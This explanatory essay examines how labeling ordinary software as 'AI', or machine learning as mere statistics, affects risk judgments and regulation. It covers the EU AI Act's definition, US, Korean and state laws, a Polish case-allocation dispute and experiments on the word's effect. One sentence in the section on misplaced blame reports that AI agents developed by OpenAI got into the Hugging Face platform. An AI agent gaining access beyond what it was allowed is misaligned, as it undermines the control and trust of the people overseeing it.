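# When Ordinary Software Is Called AI: Effects on Threat Assessment and Regulation

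## What people mean by AI and how a label can be wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a research field that began in the mid-1950s and also a loose name for the software that came out of it. Governments, companies and newspapers use "AI" for chatbots, cameras that match faces, formulas that banks have run for decades, and sometimes programs that do only what a clerk with a checklist could do. People also describe systems that learned from millions of examples as "just a database" or "just statistics". These labels lead people to draw conclusions about how capable a system is, how dangerous it is, who is responsible for its mistakes, and which laws apply to it. Critics of the term "AI" believe that many of those conclusions are wrong. Testing that belief requires some knowledge of the software, which differs mainly in where its decision steps come from.

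### Five kinds of software

In a rule-based program, people wrote every step. If a city's parking system doubles a fine after 28 days, for example, someone on the council chose that number and someone in the IT department typed it in. Rule-based programs can seem much cleverer than this. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases to turn complaints into questions. The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked with it.

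People also make hand-set point scores, but they put their judgment into numbers. A triage nurse might add two points for chest pain and one for age over 65, and send anyone with three points straight to a doctor. A group of doctors picked those numbers because they seemed sensible.

A fitted statistical model can have exactly the same shape, but its numbers are calculated from records. The most common kind, logistic regression, uses past cases with known outcomes to find the weights that make its predicted probabilities best match what happened. Lenders use it to estimate the chance that a borrower will default.

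Machine learning systems derive more of their behavior from data, so people specify less in advance. A spam filter, for example, learns which words and senders count against a new message from messages that users have flagged, not from a programmer's list. The line between machine learning and statistical models is blurry, and textbooks on machine learning often open with regression. The statistician Thomas Lumley, commenting on Language Log's *Buzzword of the year* (2022), joked that a logistic regression is statistics in one programming language, machine learning in another, and "AI if it's in PowerPoint".

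Large general models are machine learning systems of extreme scale and range. The model behind ChatGPT drafts letters, translates and writes code, whereas a spam filter only sorts mail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models use deep learning, which takes large amounts of computation to learn complex relationships from very large datasets, and building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

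### Same decisions, different label

Suppose a city's housing office wants to know which grant applications an officer should read twice. A committee agrees on three yes-or-no questions and gives each a weight. A missing document adds three points, a change of address in the past year adds two, and a first-time application adds one. Any application with three or more points goes to an officer for a second reading.

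The next city along has the same three questions and no committee. Its statistician takes several thousand old applications, notes which ones turned out to contain an error, and fits a logistic regression:

log-odds of an error = −2.60 + 1.55 × (document missing) + 0.98 × (address changed) + 0.51 × (first application)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts the log-odds *x* into a probability. This office sends an application to an officer when the probability of an error reaches 20%. If only a document is missing, the sum is −2.60 + 1.55 = −1.05, which gives a probability of 26%. The invented figures for all eight possible applications are as follows.

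| Document missing | Address changed | First application | Committee's points | Regression's probability | Second reading, city 1 | Second reading, city 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 7% | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 11% | no | no |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 17% | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 25% | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 3 | 26% | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | 37% | yes | yes |
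| yes | yes | no | 5 | 48% | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | 61% | yes | yes |

No applicant could tell from the outcome which city had handled the form. Dividing each of the statistician's weights by the largest and multiplying by three turns 1.55, 0.98 and 0.51 into 3, 1.90 and 0.99, which round to the 3, 2 and 1 on the committee's card. Yet only the second city can truthfully say that its system learned from data. The label depends on how the weights were chosen, not on what the program does to people.

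That history still matters when something goes wrong. If the offices are too hard on people who have just moved, the first city has to take the problem up with its committee, while the second has to look at its old files and the officers whose past findings went into them. The second city may also refit its formula next year, and the two systems could then differ.

The pattern in the invented example also appears in real data. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) took 165,000 cases from a large American city in which a judge had to release a defendant before trial or set bail. They fitted a logistic regression using only the defendant's age and number of missed court dates, then rescaled and rounded the weights to make a points card. They estimated that releasing everyone below 10.5 points would free 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% the judges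 freed, while the share failing to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The effect has to be estimated because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. The card did almost exactly as well as a random forest, a machine-learning method that here combined 1,000 decision trees and used 64 facts about each case.

Across 22 public datasets the gap was wider but still modest. Jung and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Five-item checklists averaged 87%, about level with logistic regression on every available feature, and the random forest reached 92%. Their explanation treats the simplification as noise added to a good score. If γ is the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class, then

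AUC after simplifying = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC before) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise with a quarter of the scores' variance takes an AUC of 90% down only to about 87%. Noise as large as the variance itself takes it to about 82%, which some users would mind.

The researchers limited their test to problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the listed features, and left out image recognition. No committee can write a points card for recognizing a face from pixels. The two-city puzzle arises when systems score and sort people on a handful of facts, as many government systems do.

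### Why the word moves

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" with three colleagues in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Bender calls it a marketing term even then, because the four needed one name for a varied set of problems and some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Nobody has defined it precisely since. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), written by a study panel that Stanford University convened, says the lack of a precise definition probably helped the field to grow. It places thermostats and calculators on the same spectrum of intelligence as Go-playing programs and the human brain. On a view that wide, calling the parking system AI is correct but tells the listener very little.

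Software has tended to lose the name "AI" once it succeeds. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". This pattern is now usually called the "AI effect", and *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) starts from McCorduck's passage. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the magazine *American Heritage*, once the excitement passed, most people concluded only that chess comes down to a mass of calculation.

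Krašovec thinks people deny that machines are intelligent as a defense, because they cannot easily imagine intelligence without self-awareness and don't want to grant a machine self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that people learned that playing chess well doesn't require intelligence. Even Krašovec doesn't call early programs that only applied preset rules intelligent, and reserves the word for deep learning. Whichever explanation is right, software that works loses the AI label. Work has sometimes also lost the label because AI was out of fashion. Bender notes that during the "AI winters", when funders had lost enthusiasm for the field, researchers kept working on the same practical problems, often without calling them AI.

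Since the 2010s companies have had a financial reason to call themselves AI companies. Barclays' *New research from MMC Ventures identifies 'the age of the AI entrepreneur'* (2019) presents a study by the venture capital firm MMC Ventures, published with the bank, which found that one in 12 new European startups was an AI company, up from one in 50 in 2013. According to the French business school HEC Paris, MMC found that only 1,580 of 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 countries fitted the description, and that companies with the label could attract 15 to 50% more funding than other technology firms. TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype* points out that outside databases such as Crunchbase had often applied the label and the companies had merely failed to correct it, so the other 1,250 had not necessarily lied. MMC's check also relied on websites and product documents,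 so a firm that used machine learning without saying so would have failed it. The funding gap does not prove that the label alone brought in the money.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, observe that public debate and financial markets now largely equate AI with large language models, although the term covers far more. Bender argues that sellers of quite different products can benefit from the impression that a fluent chatbot makes. People also apply the term too narrowly, overlooking machine learning in products that don't converse with users. In a Gallup (2025) survey of 3,975 American adults in late 2024, only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Semafor reported that most recognized AI in voice assistants like Siri, but fewer did in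 weather apps, maps and streaming services.

### Two errors and where they could lead

Overlabeling is calling software AI when it only follows rules that people wrote or runs a long-established calculation. Underlabeling is describing a machine-learning system as a database, a search or ordinary statistics. Both definitions depend on the modern meaning of "AI". Logic Theorist, the first celebrated AI program, proved theorems in 1956 using methods that people had devised by hand, and calling it AI would not have seemed wrong at the time.

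Bender and Luccioni and LaCroix would go further and say that "AI" never referred to one coherent kind of thing. Even if that is true, the label can still give people false beliefs. Whether a person wrote the steps that software follows or a program derived them from data is a matter of fact, so a word that leads a buyer or a judge to the wrong answer has misled them, however vague it is.

The most obvious consequence of a wrong label would be that people misjudge danger. A database lookup returns the record somebody asked for, or nothing. A face search returns the closest faces it holds, even when the right person is not among them. A police officer who thinks a face search works like a database lookup will trust a match too much. Calling a plain program AI could make it look more capable or more unpredictable than it is. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that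 the term can affect how people view a system's abilities. They also show that a product category reveals little about how a system works. Military decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a commander, ran on hand-built decision trees in the 1970s, and developers now train them on data. An objection to the opacity of a trained model does not apply to a decision tree that anybody can read.

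People may also put the blame in the wrong place. They may blame an AI for a harm caused by weights that a committee chose, or blame a simple lookup when a trained model guessed. Even an accurate label can mislead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology. They assert this without measuring it. The agents really were AI, so if they are right, the problem was what people took the word to excuse.

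A third possibility is that a rule covers the wrong things. A law that covers only systems that learn from data would apply to the second housing office but not the first, though an applicant would get the same treatment at either. If the law's purpose was to protect applicants, lawyers would call it under-inclusive. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, list what people now call AI, from spam filters and Google Maps to rent-setting algorithms and companion chatbots, and complain that grouping them together makes every bill look like a referendum on technological progress. A legislature can write its own definition of AI, as it does for "vehicle" or "employer", so Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that policy to govern "AI" must necessarily fail. The useful question is whether the definition covers what the rule is meant to address.

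The last consequence is miscounting. Counting European AI startups by label would have overstated the number that passed MMC's check by 79%. Counts of users vary just as much, depending on the question asked. Brookings cites the Gallup figures alongside a Pew survey in which 57% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week and 33% said they had ever used an AI chatbot. Any of these numbers could be reported as "the share of Americans who use AI", so a forecaster who picked one without reading the survey question could be badly wrong.

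So far these are only ways a label could mislead, and no single kind of evidence can test them all. Reading a statute can establish which programs it covers, but not what people believe about them. Experiments can isolate the effect of a word by showing two groups the same system under different names, though the participants usually have nothing at stake. Enforcement files include only the false labels that somebody investigated. A good case report traces one harm to its cause but doesn't establish how common that cause is. Statistical counts measure frequency without establishing cause, and their results depend on the definition used. Treaty records and export control lists contain the words that governments were willing to commit to, which may differ from the words that alarmed them. The claim that labels distort deserves most confidence where several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses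 support it.

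## How recent statutes define AI, tested on six programs

One of the two invented housing offices scored grant applications with points that a committee chose. The other used weights that a statistician calculated from old files. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), software that helps an authority decide who gets public benefits can count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. The committee's points almost certainly fall outside that definition. The statistician's regression is harder to classify, and the European Commission's attempt to settle the question made it harder.

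### Seven elements, one of which does the work

Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators had issued only ethics guidelines and recommendations when the EU chose binding rules. A law that imposes fines needs a clear boundary for what counts as AI, which an ethics guideline can leave vague.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt once in use, and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. The system also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

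The term "machine-based" excludes a checklist on paper but not the same checklist in a spreadsheet. The autonomy requirement excludes only tools that a person operates entirely by hand. The Commission considers a program independent enough if it works out the result by itself, as a parking-fine program does, even if a person types in the inputs. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act uses the word "may", so a model that stops learning on the day of its release still qualifies. Every program has an objective. Ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations, as the Commission concedes, and almost anything connected to a network can influence a virtual environment.

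The remaining element is inference. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes it as producing outputs from inputs and also as the ability of AI systems to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The first part would cover a pocket calculator, so the Commission reads "infers how to" as mainly about the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to work out how the system will turn inputs into outputs. This makes the EU's definition largely technique-based, meaning that it depends on how the software works or was made, and it would therefore treat the two housing offices differently.

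Recital 12 recognizes both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques. The latter include expert systems, in which a program reasons over facts and rules that specialists have supplied. But the recital also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the two statements are in tension. Doctors wrote every rule in an early diagnostic expert system, yet the Commission names such systems as a prominent example of AI.

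They can be reconciled, because the doctors wrote the rules but the software's engine selects which ones to chain together for a given patient. The engine may therefore reach a conclusion that no doctor had written down. A parking program has no rules that chain together. Many real programs fall in between, with a few hundred rules that trigger one another, and the Commission gives no test for classifying them. It also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those that count as AI.

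### Four kinds of software the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude four groups of systems. The easiest exclusion to accept is basic data processing, which covers database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and dashboards that chart last month's sales. These systems follow fixed instructions "without any 'learning, reasoning or modelling'" at any stage of their lifecycle.

The Commission excludes what it calls classical heuristics, which are programs that find good-enough answers with rules of thumb. Its example is a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Deep Blue, a famous AI system of the 1990s, played largely in this way, so it would probably not count as AI in the EU today. The Commission's reason is that such programs need no prior learning from data. But expert systems, which it does count as AI, don't need to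 learn from data either, and the Commission lists "searching" among the operations that knowledge-based AI uses to reason.

The third group the Commission excludes is simple prediction systems, meaning any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Its examples are all close to trivial, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average or predicting that a share will trade at its historical mean price. The Commission's phrase, an estimator with the "mean" strategy, matches an option for dummy models in scikit-learn, a popular programming library. People use these models as a baseline that any serious model should beat.

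The exclusion is harmless if the Commission meant only dummy models, but its wording covers more than that. In Jung and colleagues' bail data, a two-item points card did almost exactly as well as a random forest of 1,000 trees. If a fitted two-variable score counts as a "basic" rule, then a basic rule can achieve the forest's performance, and the forest is not AI. The same software would be AI on a dataset where the forest did better than the score. A developer would have to run the comparison to find out whether the law applied, and the answer could change with next year's data.

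The remaining group, "systems for improving mathematical optimisation", contains software that clearly learns. The Commission includes machine-learning models that imitate the physics of clouds to speed up a weather forecast, and models that predict traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth. They are exempt because they make an established calculation run faster. This exclusion is sensible, since speeding up a cloud simulation does not cause anyone to lose a benefit, but it also leads to the difficulty over regression.

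### Is a logistic regression AI?

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission adds that those models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing".

A lender with a regression-based credit score will naturally read this as an exemption. But *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organization, the day after the guidelines first came out, argues that regression falls outside the definition only where it speeds up some other computation. Three paragraphs later in the guidelines, the Commission contrasts such speed-ups with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit is a decision-making model,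 so on this view it stays inside the Act.

That argument has a weakness, because the passage about adjustments seems to describe systems that change themselves while running, and the usual credit score doesn't change until somebody refits it. ICCL has a better argument from Recital 12. According to the recital, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. The recital hardly allows the Commission to accept that the regressions can infer and then deny that they go beyond basic data processing.

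The guidelines are also inconsistent. The Commission defines basic data processing as processing without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Fitting a logistic regression is modelling in any normal sense of the word, and it matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, where the first example is a spam filter. Many spam filters have been logistic regressions, so the guidelines seem to treat the same method as AI when it classifies email but as basic data processing when it classifies borrowers.

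The Commission also suggests that one sign a system is only basic data processing could be that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre and says that length of use should be irrelevant. The Commission's suggestion is more or less the AI effect in official guidance, because a technique could count as AI under the law at first and stop counting after many years of use.

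The hint is partly reasonable, because old methods are often well understood and supervisors may already know how to check them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that existing legislation in this field already sets stringent rules for using such models. But a technique's age is little help in judging a particular use of it, since anybody can fit an old method to bad data. The Commission doesn't apply the hint consistently either. Banks have used neural networks to catch card fraud since the early 1990s, yet the guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as a clear example of AI.

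Neither the 2025 guidelines nor anyone's reading of paragraph 42, including mine, is binding. As the Commission acknowledges, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's later drafts point both ways on whether logistic regression is covered. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) repeat that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" is in scope, and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition. But according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the same set of drafts classes credit-scoring models in consumer lending and mortgages as high-risk, while leaving out systems that only set prices. Logistic regression has been the standard method in credit scoring for decades, so if the Commission meant to exempt it, the credit-scoring entry would miss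 much of the industry it describes.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as lending. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### How the regression moved without changing

The regression would clearly have counted as AI under the Commission's first proposal, of April 2021, which defined an AI system as software built with techniques from an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

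Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, a group of lawyers from the Robotics and AI Law Society, complained in a 2021 assessment that the proposal's definition would cover almost any computer program. The member states' governments dropped the statistical entry in their version of December 2022. The European Parliament preferred wording close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose definition many countries borrow. The final Act follows the OECD's revised text of 2023, and it relies on the word "infers" instead of the annex.

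Definitional drift is a change, over time or between institutions, in what the term "AI" covers. For example, a bank's credit score that stayed the same from 2021 to 2025 would have been AI under the draft, probably AI under the Act, and apparently not AI under the guidelines. Anyone who counted "AI systems in European banking" across those years would have found a sharp fall caused only by the changing definition.

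### The American and Korean texts

The US has no general AI law, but it has several federal definitions of AI. For example, 15 U.S.C. 9401, part of a law to coordinate federal AI research, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The system must perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to come up with options. A radar-guided gun that tracks an incoming missile, estimates its path and selects it as a target fits that description quite well, even if engineers wrote all of its rules. Meeting the definition has little effect, because the section imposes no duties.

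The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, does impose duties on federal agencies. Its memo M-25-21, of April 2025, uses another definition, from a 2019 defense act, which includes any system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". On its own, that might cover a thermostat, so the budget office excludes systems whose behavior follows only from human-defined rules. But it also tells agencies that no system is too simple to count as AI, whatever the type of model or the amount of training data. A small regression model fitted to data is therefore AI under the memo, whereas the EU seems to treat it as ordinary software.

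US states have borrowed the word "infers" from the EU AI Act's definition of AI, but not the Act's explanation of it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". It has no counterpart to the EU Act's Recital 12, so a court would have to decide whether a rule-based program infers anything. In practice this may not matter much, because the Texas law mostly prohibits deliberate misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm.

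Colorado used almost the same definition in its AI Act of 2024 but exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets from the high-risk rules unless they made, or were a substantial factor in, a consequential decision about a person. A spreadsheet used to reject mortgage applicants could have lost its exemption. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a law on "automated decision-making technology" that starts in January 2027. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences consequential decisions about people, so applying it doesn't require a definition of AI.

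California's privacy agency had already taken this route. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. This function-based definition depends on what the system does, whatever the method, so it would treat the committee's points and the statistician's weights the same way. The rules instead draw the line at human review, excluding a business that has a qualified person review each result before deciding. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has had a similar provision since 2018, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice did not have to decide whether a credit score was AI to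 hold that producing one can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The laws on the most powerful models avoid the difficulty in another way, by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 defines an AI model, but it covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on computation and revenue. Fitting a 20-factor regression to a million loans takes about 10¹⁰ operations, some ten million billion times fewer, so the threshold clearly excludes it. But the threshold measures computation rather than danger, and a developer who finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall below it.

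South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. It is unclear whether a checklist implements "judgment" under this definition. The act also lists high-impact uses, including loan screening, and adds safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

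### Six programs, five laws

These differences are easier to judge on particular programs. The first three score or charge people:

- Income averaging divides a welfare claimant's yearly earnings by 26 and treats the result as income in every fortnight. Anyone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appears to owe money.
- The bail checklist adds up points that a panel of judges chose, and a judge sees the total.
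- The credit score is a logistic regression that a private bank has fitted to past loans.

The other three programs are a machine-learning model that predicts where in a city crimes will occur, a radar-guided naval gun that fires on fixed rules, and a large language model. An asterisk in the table marks a use that the law does not cover, regardless of the software.

| Program | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 | California automated-decision rules | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Frontier laws (California, New York, Illinois) |
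|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income averaging by a welfare agency | Not AI | Not AI | Fits the definition* | Unclear | Not covered |
| Bail checklist with hand-set points | Not AI | Not AI* | Not covered* | Unclear | Not covered |
| Logistic-regression credit score | Disputed; high-risk if AI | AI* | Covered if it replaces a human decision, with exemptions for some financial data | AI; high-impact in loan screening | Not covered |
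| Crime-location model | AI, but not on the high-risk list | AI* | Not covered* | AI | Not covered |
| Radar-guided gun with fixed rules | Not AI* | Not AI* | Not covered* | Outside the act if designated for defense* | Not covered |
| Large language model | AI; duties depend on use, plus separate rules for general models | AI | Covered only if it replaces a human decision | AI | Covered above the compute threshold |

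As the asterisks show, whether a program counts as AI often doesn't affect whether a law covers it. The EU Act doesn't cover the gun because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a gun that ran on a neural network either. The federal memo binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to city police, state courts or private banks, and it doesn't cover national security systems. California's privacy rules apply to businesses, so they don't stop the welfare agency from averaging incomes.

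Qualifying as AI doesn't guarantee regulation either. The EU AI Act's high-risk entries on policing cover systems that assess people or evidence. A model that scores only streets and neighborhoods is an AI system but carries almost no duties, although it may greatly increase policing on the streets it selects. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

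The definition does determine whether the Act covers income averaging, the bail checklist and, depending on paragraph 42, the credit score. All three directly affect people's money or liberty. If the high-risk rules are meant to protect people from careless automated judgments, the Act covers too little here and misses one of the crudest programs in the table. Someone wrongly put in debt by income averaging might still have a claim under the GDPR or ordinary administrative law, so the gap in the Act does not necessarily leave that person unprotected.

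The result in the bail row also depends on how the panel chose the card's points, which nobody in the courtroom could see. If the panel had taken them from a regression and rounded them, as Jung and colleagues did, the rules would no longer be defined solely by people, and the card might count as AI even with the same numbers printed on it.

### The random draw that became AI

In a Polish case, people applied the AI label to a program that meets none of these definitions. The program, SLPS, assigns court cases to judges. The Ministry of Justice built it and does not publish its source code. The dispute started with two appeals over late commercial payments. The administrators of the Warsaw Regional Court released a judge from cases she already had, and SLPS drew a replacement. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether a bench formed in this way was still an independent tribunal established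 by law.

In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025), the Warsaw court describes SLPS as a "random number generator" and cites recital 61 of the AI Act, which concerns AI in the courts. That citation seems to have been enough for CADE's news report on the case, *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*, to call the system "AI-driven" and "powered by AI" and put it among the judicial tools that the Act treats as high-risk.

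A random draw under rules set by ministerial regulation neither derives a model from data nor reasons over encoded knowledge. Calling it AI is overlabeling, and it is hard to find a definition in force that would cover it. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* notes that a random number generator "is not obviously an AI system" and that the Act did not apply to these events anyway. On that account, the Warsaw court used the recital as a source of principle, since lawmakers who worried about errors and opacity in judicial AI had reason to worry about a secret draw too.

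That worry was reasonable. A person who cannot inspect the code cannot check that the draw is random, whether or not the code contains a neural network. But the AI label could mislead people about the source of the problem. Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in March 2026, found fault mainly with the human step before the draw. He proposed that EU law rules out national legislation that lets court administrators take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. He accepted random allocation by itself if it came with safeguards against arbitrary use and interference.

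Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports the Court's ruling of 15 October 2026. The Court held that a bench that receives cases by random draw, after the first judge is released at her own request, counts as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even if the judge concerned cannot challenge the reassignment. It added that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorized interference. These requirements apply to any software that allocates cases. The mislabel could have given CADE's readers the wrong idea of what was at stake, but there is no sign that it altered the law.

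EU Law Radar also lists a reference from a court in Sofia, Bulgaria, that may provide a purer test. It concerns an expert witness who used software to prepare his report, and one of its ten questions is whether that software is a high-risk AI system.

### Narrow, broad or no definition at all

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, would advise legislators to stop using the term "AI". In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, he argues that a good legal definition should be neither over-inclusive (covering things outside the rule's purpose) nor under-inclusive, and that people should be able to understand it and apply it to a given system. He finds that no existing definition of AI meets these requirements. He proposes starting with the risk, then defining the systems that cause it by their design, use or capabilities. For example, a rule on discriminatory lending would cover credit decisions,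 and a rule on physical accidents would cover machines that move among people.

The table supports him to a fair extent. The rules that sort the programs most cleanly hardly rely on the word "AI". California's rules depend on decisions, and the frontier laws depend on compute. The EU Act already follows his advice in part, since its high-risk annex is a list of uses. But a system must meet the Act's definition of AI before that list applies, and the dispute about regression is over whether it meets that definition.

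Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, wanted the definition to be as broad as possible. She wrote *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI* in 2022, when governments were trying to narrow the Commission's draft. She argued that if the law covers only sophisticated machine learning, companies can escape responsibility by claiming that their product is something else. Paragraph 42 shows that her fear was realistic, because it would encourage this kind of underlabeling. A lender that now uses a random forest could switch to a regression, lose a little accuracy, and claim to be outside the Act.

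A regression with a dozen weights is much easier to inspect than a model with a thousand decision trees, so the requirements for it can be lighter. But it shouldn't be exempt, because an inspector can find an unfair weight only if somebody has a duty to let the inspector look.

The critics of the 2021 draft were also partly right that its definition was too broad. It covered nearly all software, but most of that software would have had no duties under the draft, as under the Act. The breadth would have caused problems in high-risk uses. A benefits office would have had to treat its spreadsheets like a trained model, and even document training data that did not exist.

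That last difficulty suggests that legislators need not use one definition of AI for every duty. Some of the EU's high-risk duties, such as checking the training data for bias, make sense only for software that learned from examples. The duties to tell people that a program took part in the decision, keep records, test for errors, and give a human the power to overrule the program make sense whether or not the software learned. Income averaging would have failed almost any honest test for errors. A law could apply the data duties to machine learning and the rest to all automated decision systems. The two housing offices would then have different duties only where their software differed.

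## Experiments and surveys on what the word AI does to judgment

Experiments that vary only a system's name can measure how the name affects people's opinions. Participants are randomly assigned a name to read, so a consistent difference in their answers comes from the word. Nobody can tell from the AI Act whether CADE changed anyone's opinion by calling Poland's random draw of judges "AI-driven".

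### One system, ten names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In one, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated what it referred to on scales from 1 to 5, without any description of the system.

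People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than "computer program" (2.39 against 1.76) on a scale with items about having intentions and a mind of one's own. They also thought that humans could control a computer program better (3.91 against 3.52). For competence, "computer program" scored 4.10 and "artificial intelligence" 4.01, a difference that could easily be chance. Calling a plain program AI might therefore make it seem more like an agent and harder to control, as critics of the label fear, but not more capable.

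Underlabeling had a clearer effect on perceived competence. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44 and "decision support system", the usual military term for software that advises commanders, scored 3.45. Judging by these ratings, lay readers would expect less of a trained targeting model if an army called it a decision support system than if a newspaper called it AI.

The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in competence ratings, 14% for controllability and human-likeness, and 11% for complexity. Those are sizable shares for a change of one word, but the participants had no other information to judge by. When Langer and colleagues asked the same people to compare the system with a human at 13 specific tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no detectable difference. The researchers suspect that the comparison made people think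 of every term as "not a human".

In the other experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version a decision-maker assigns Chris to check a machine part, and in the other it rates his performance from recordings of his customer calls. The story called the decision-maker a manager or gave it one of six technical names, and said that it decided without human intervention. Participants then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

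| Name in the story | Rating Chris's calls: fairness | Rating Chris's calls: trust | Assigning a check: fairness | Assigning a check: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
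| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

Calling the software that rated an employee's calls a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of AI raised perceived fairness by about 0.7 standard deviations and trust by about 1.0, both large effects. This suggests that a company could reduce resistance to automated performance reviews by not calling its software AI. But when the system only assigned a check, "sophisticated statistical model" drew the lowest trust of any name tested, so the results don't support a general claim that the word "AI" makes people more or less trusting.

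Calling the software "artificial intelligence" instead of a "computer program" made little difference in either story. The gaps were at most 0.34 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 40 to 48 people in each group. The task mattered far more than the label. People trusted an AI about two and a half points more to assign a maintenance check than to judge a worker.

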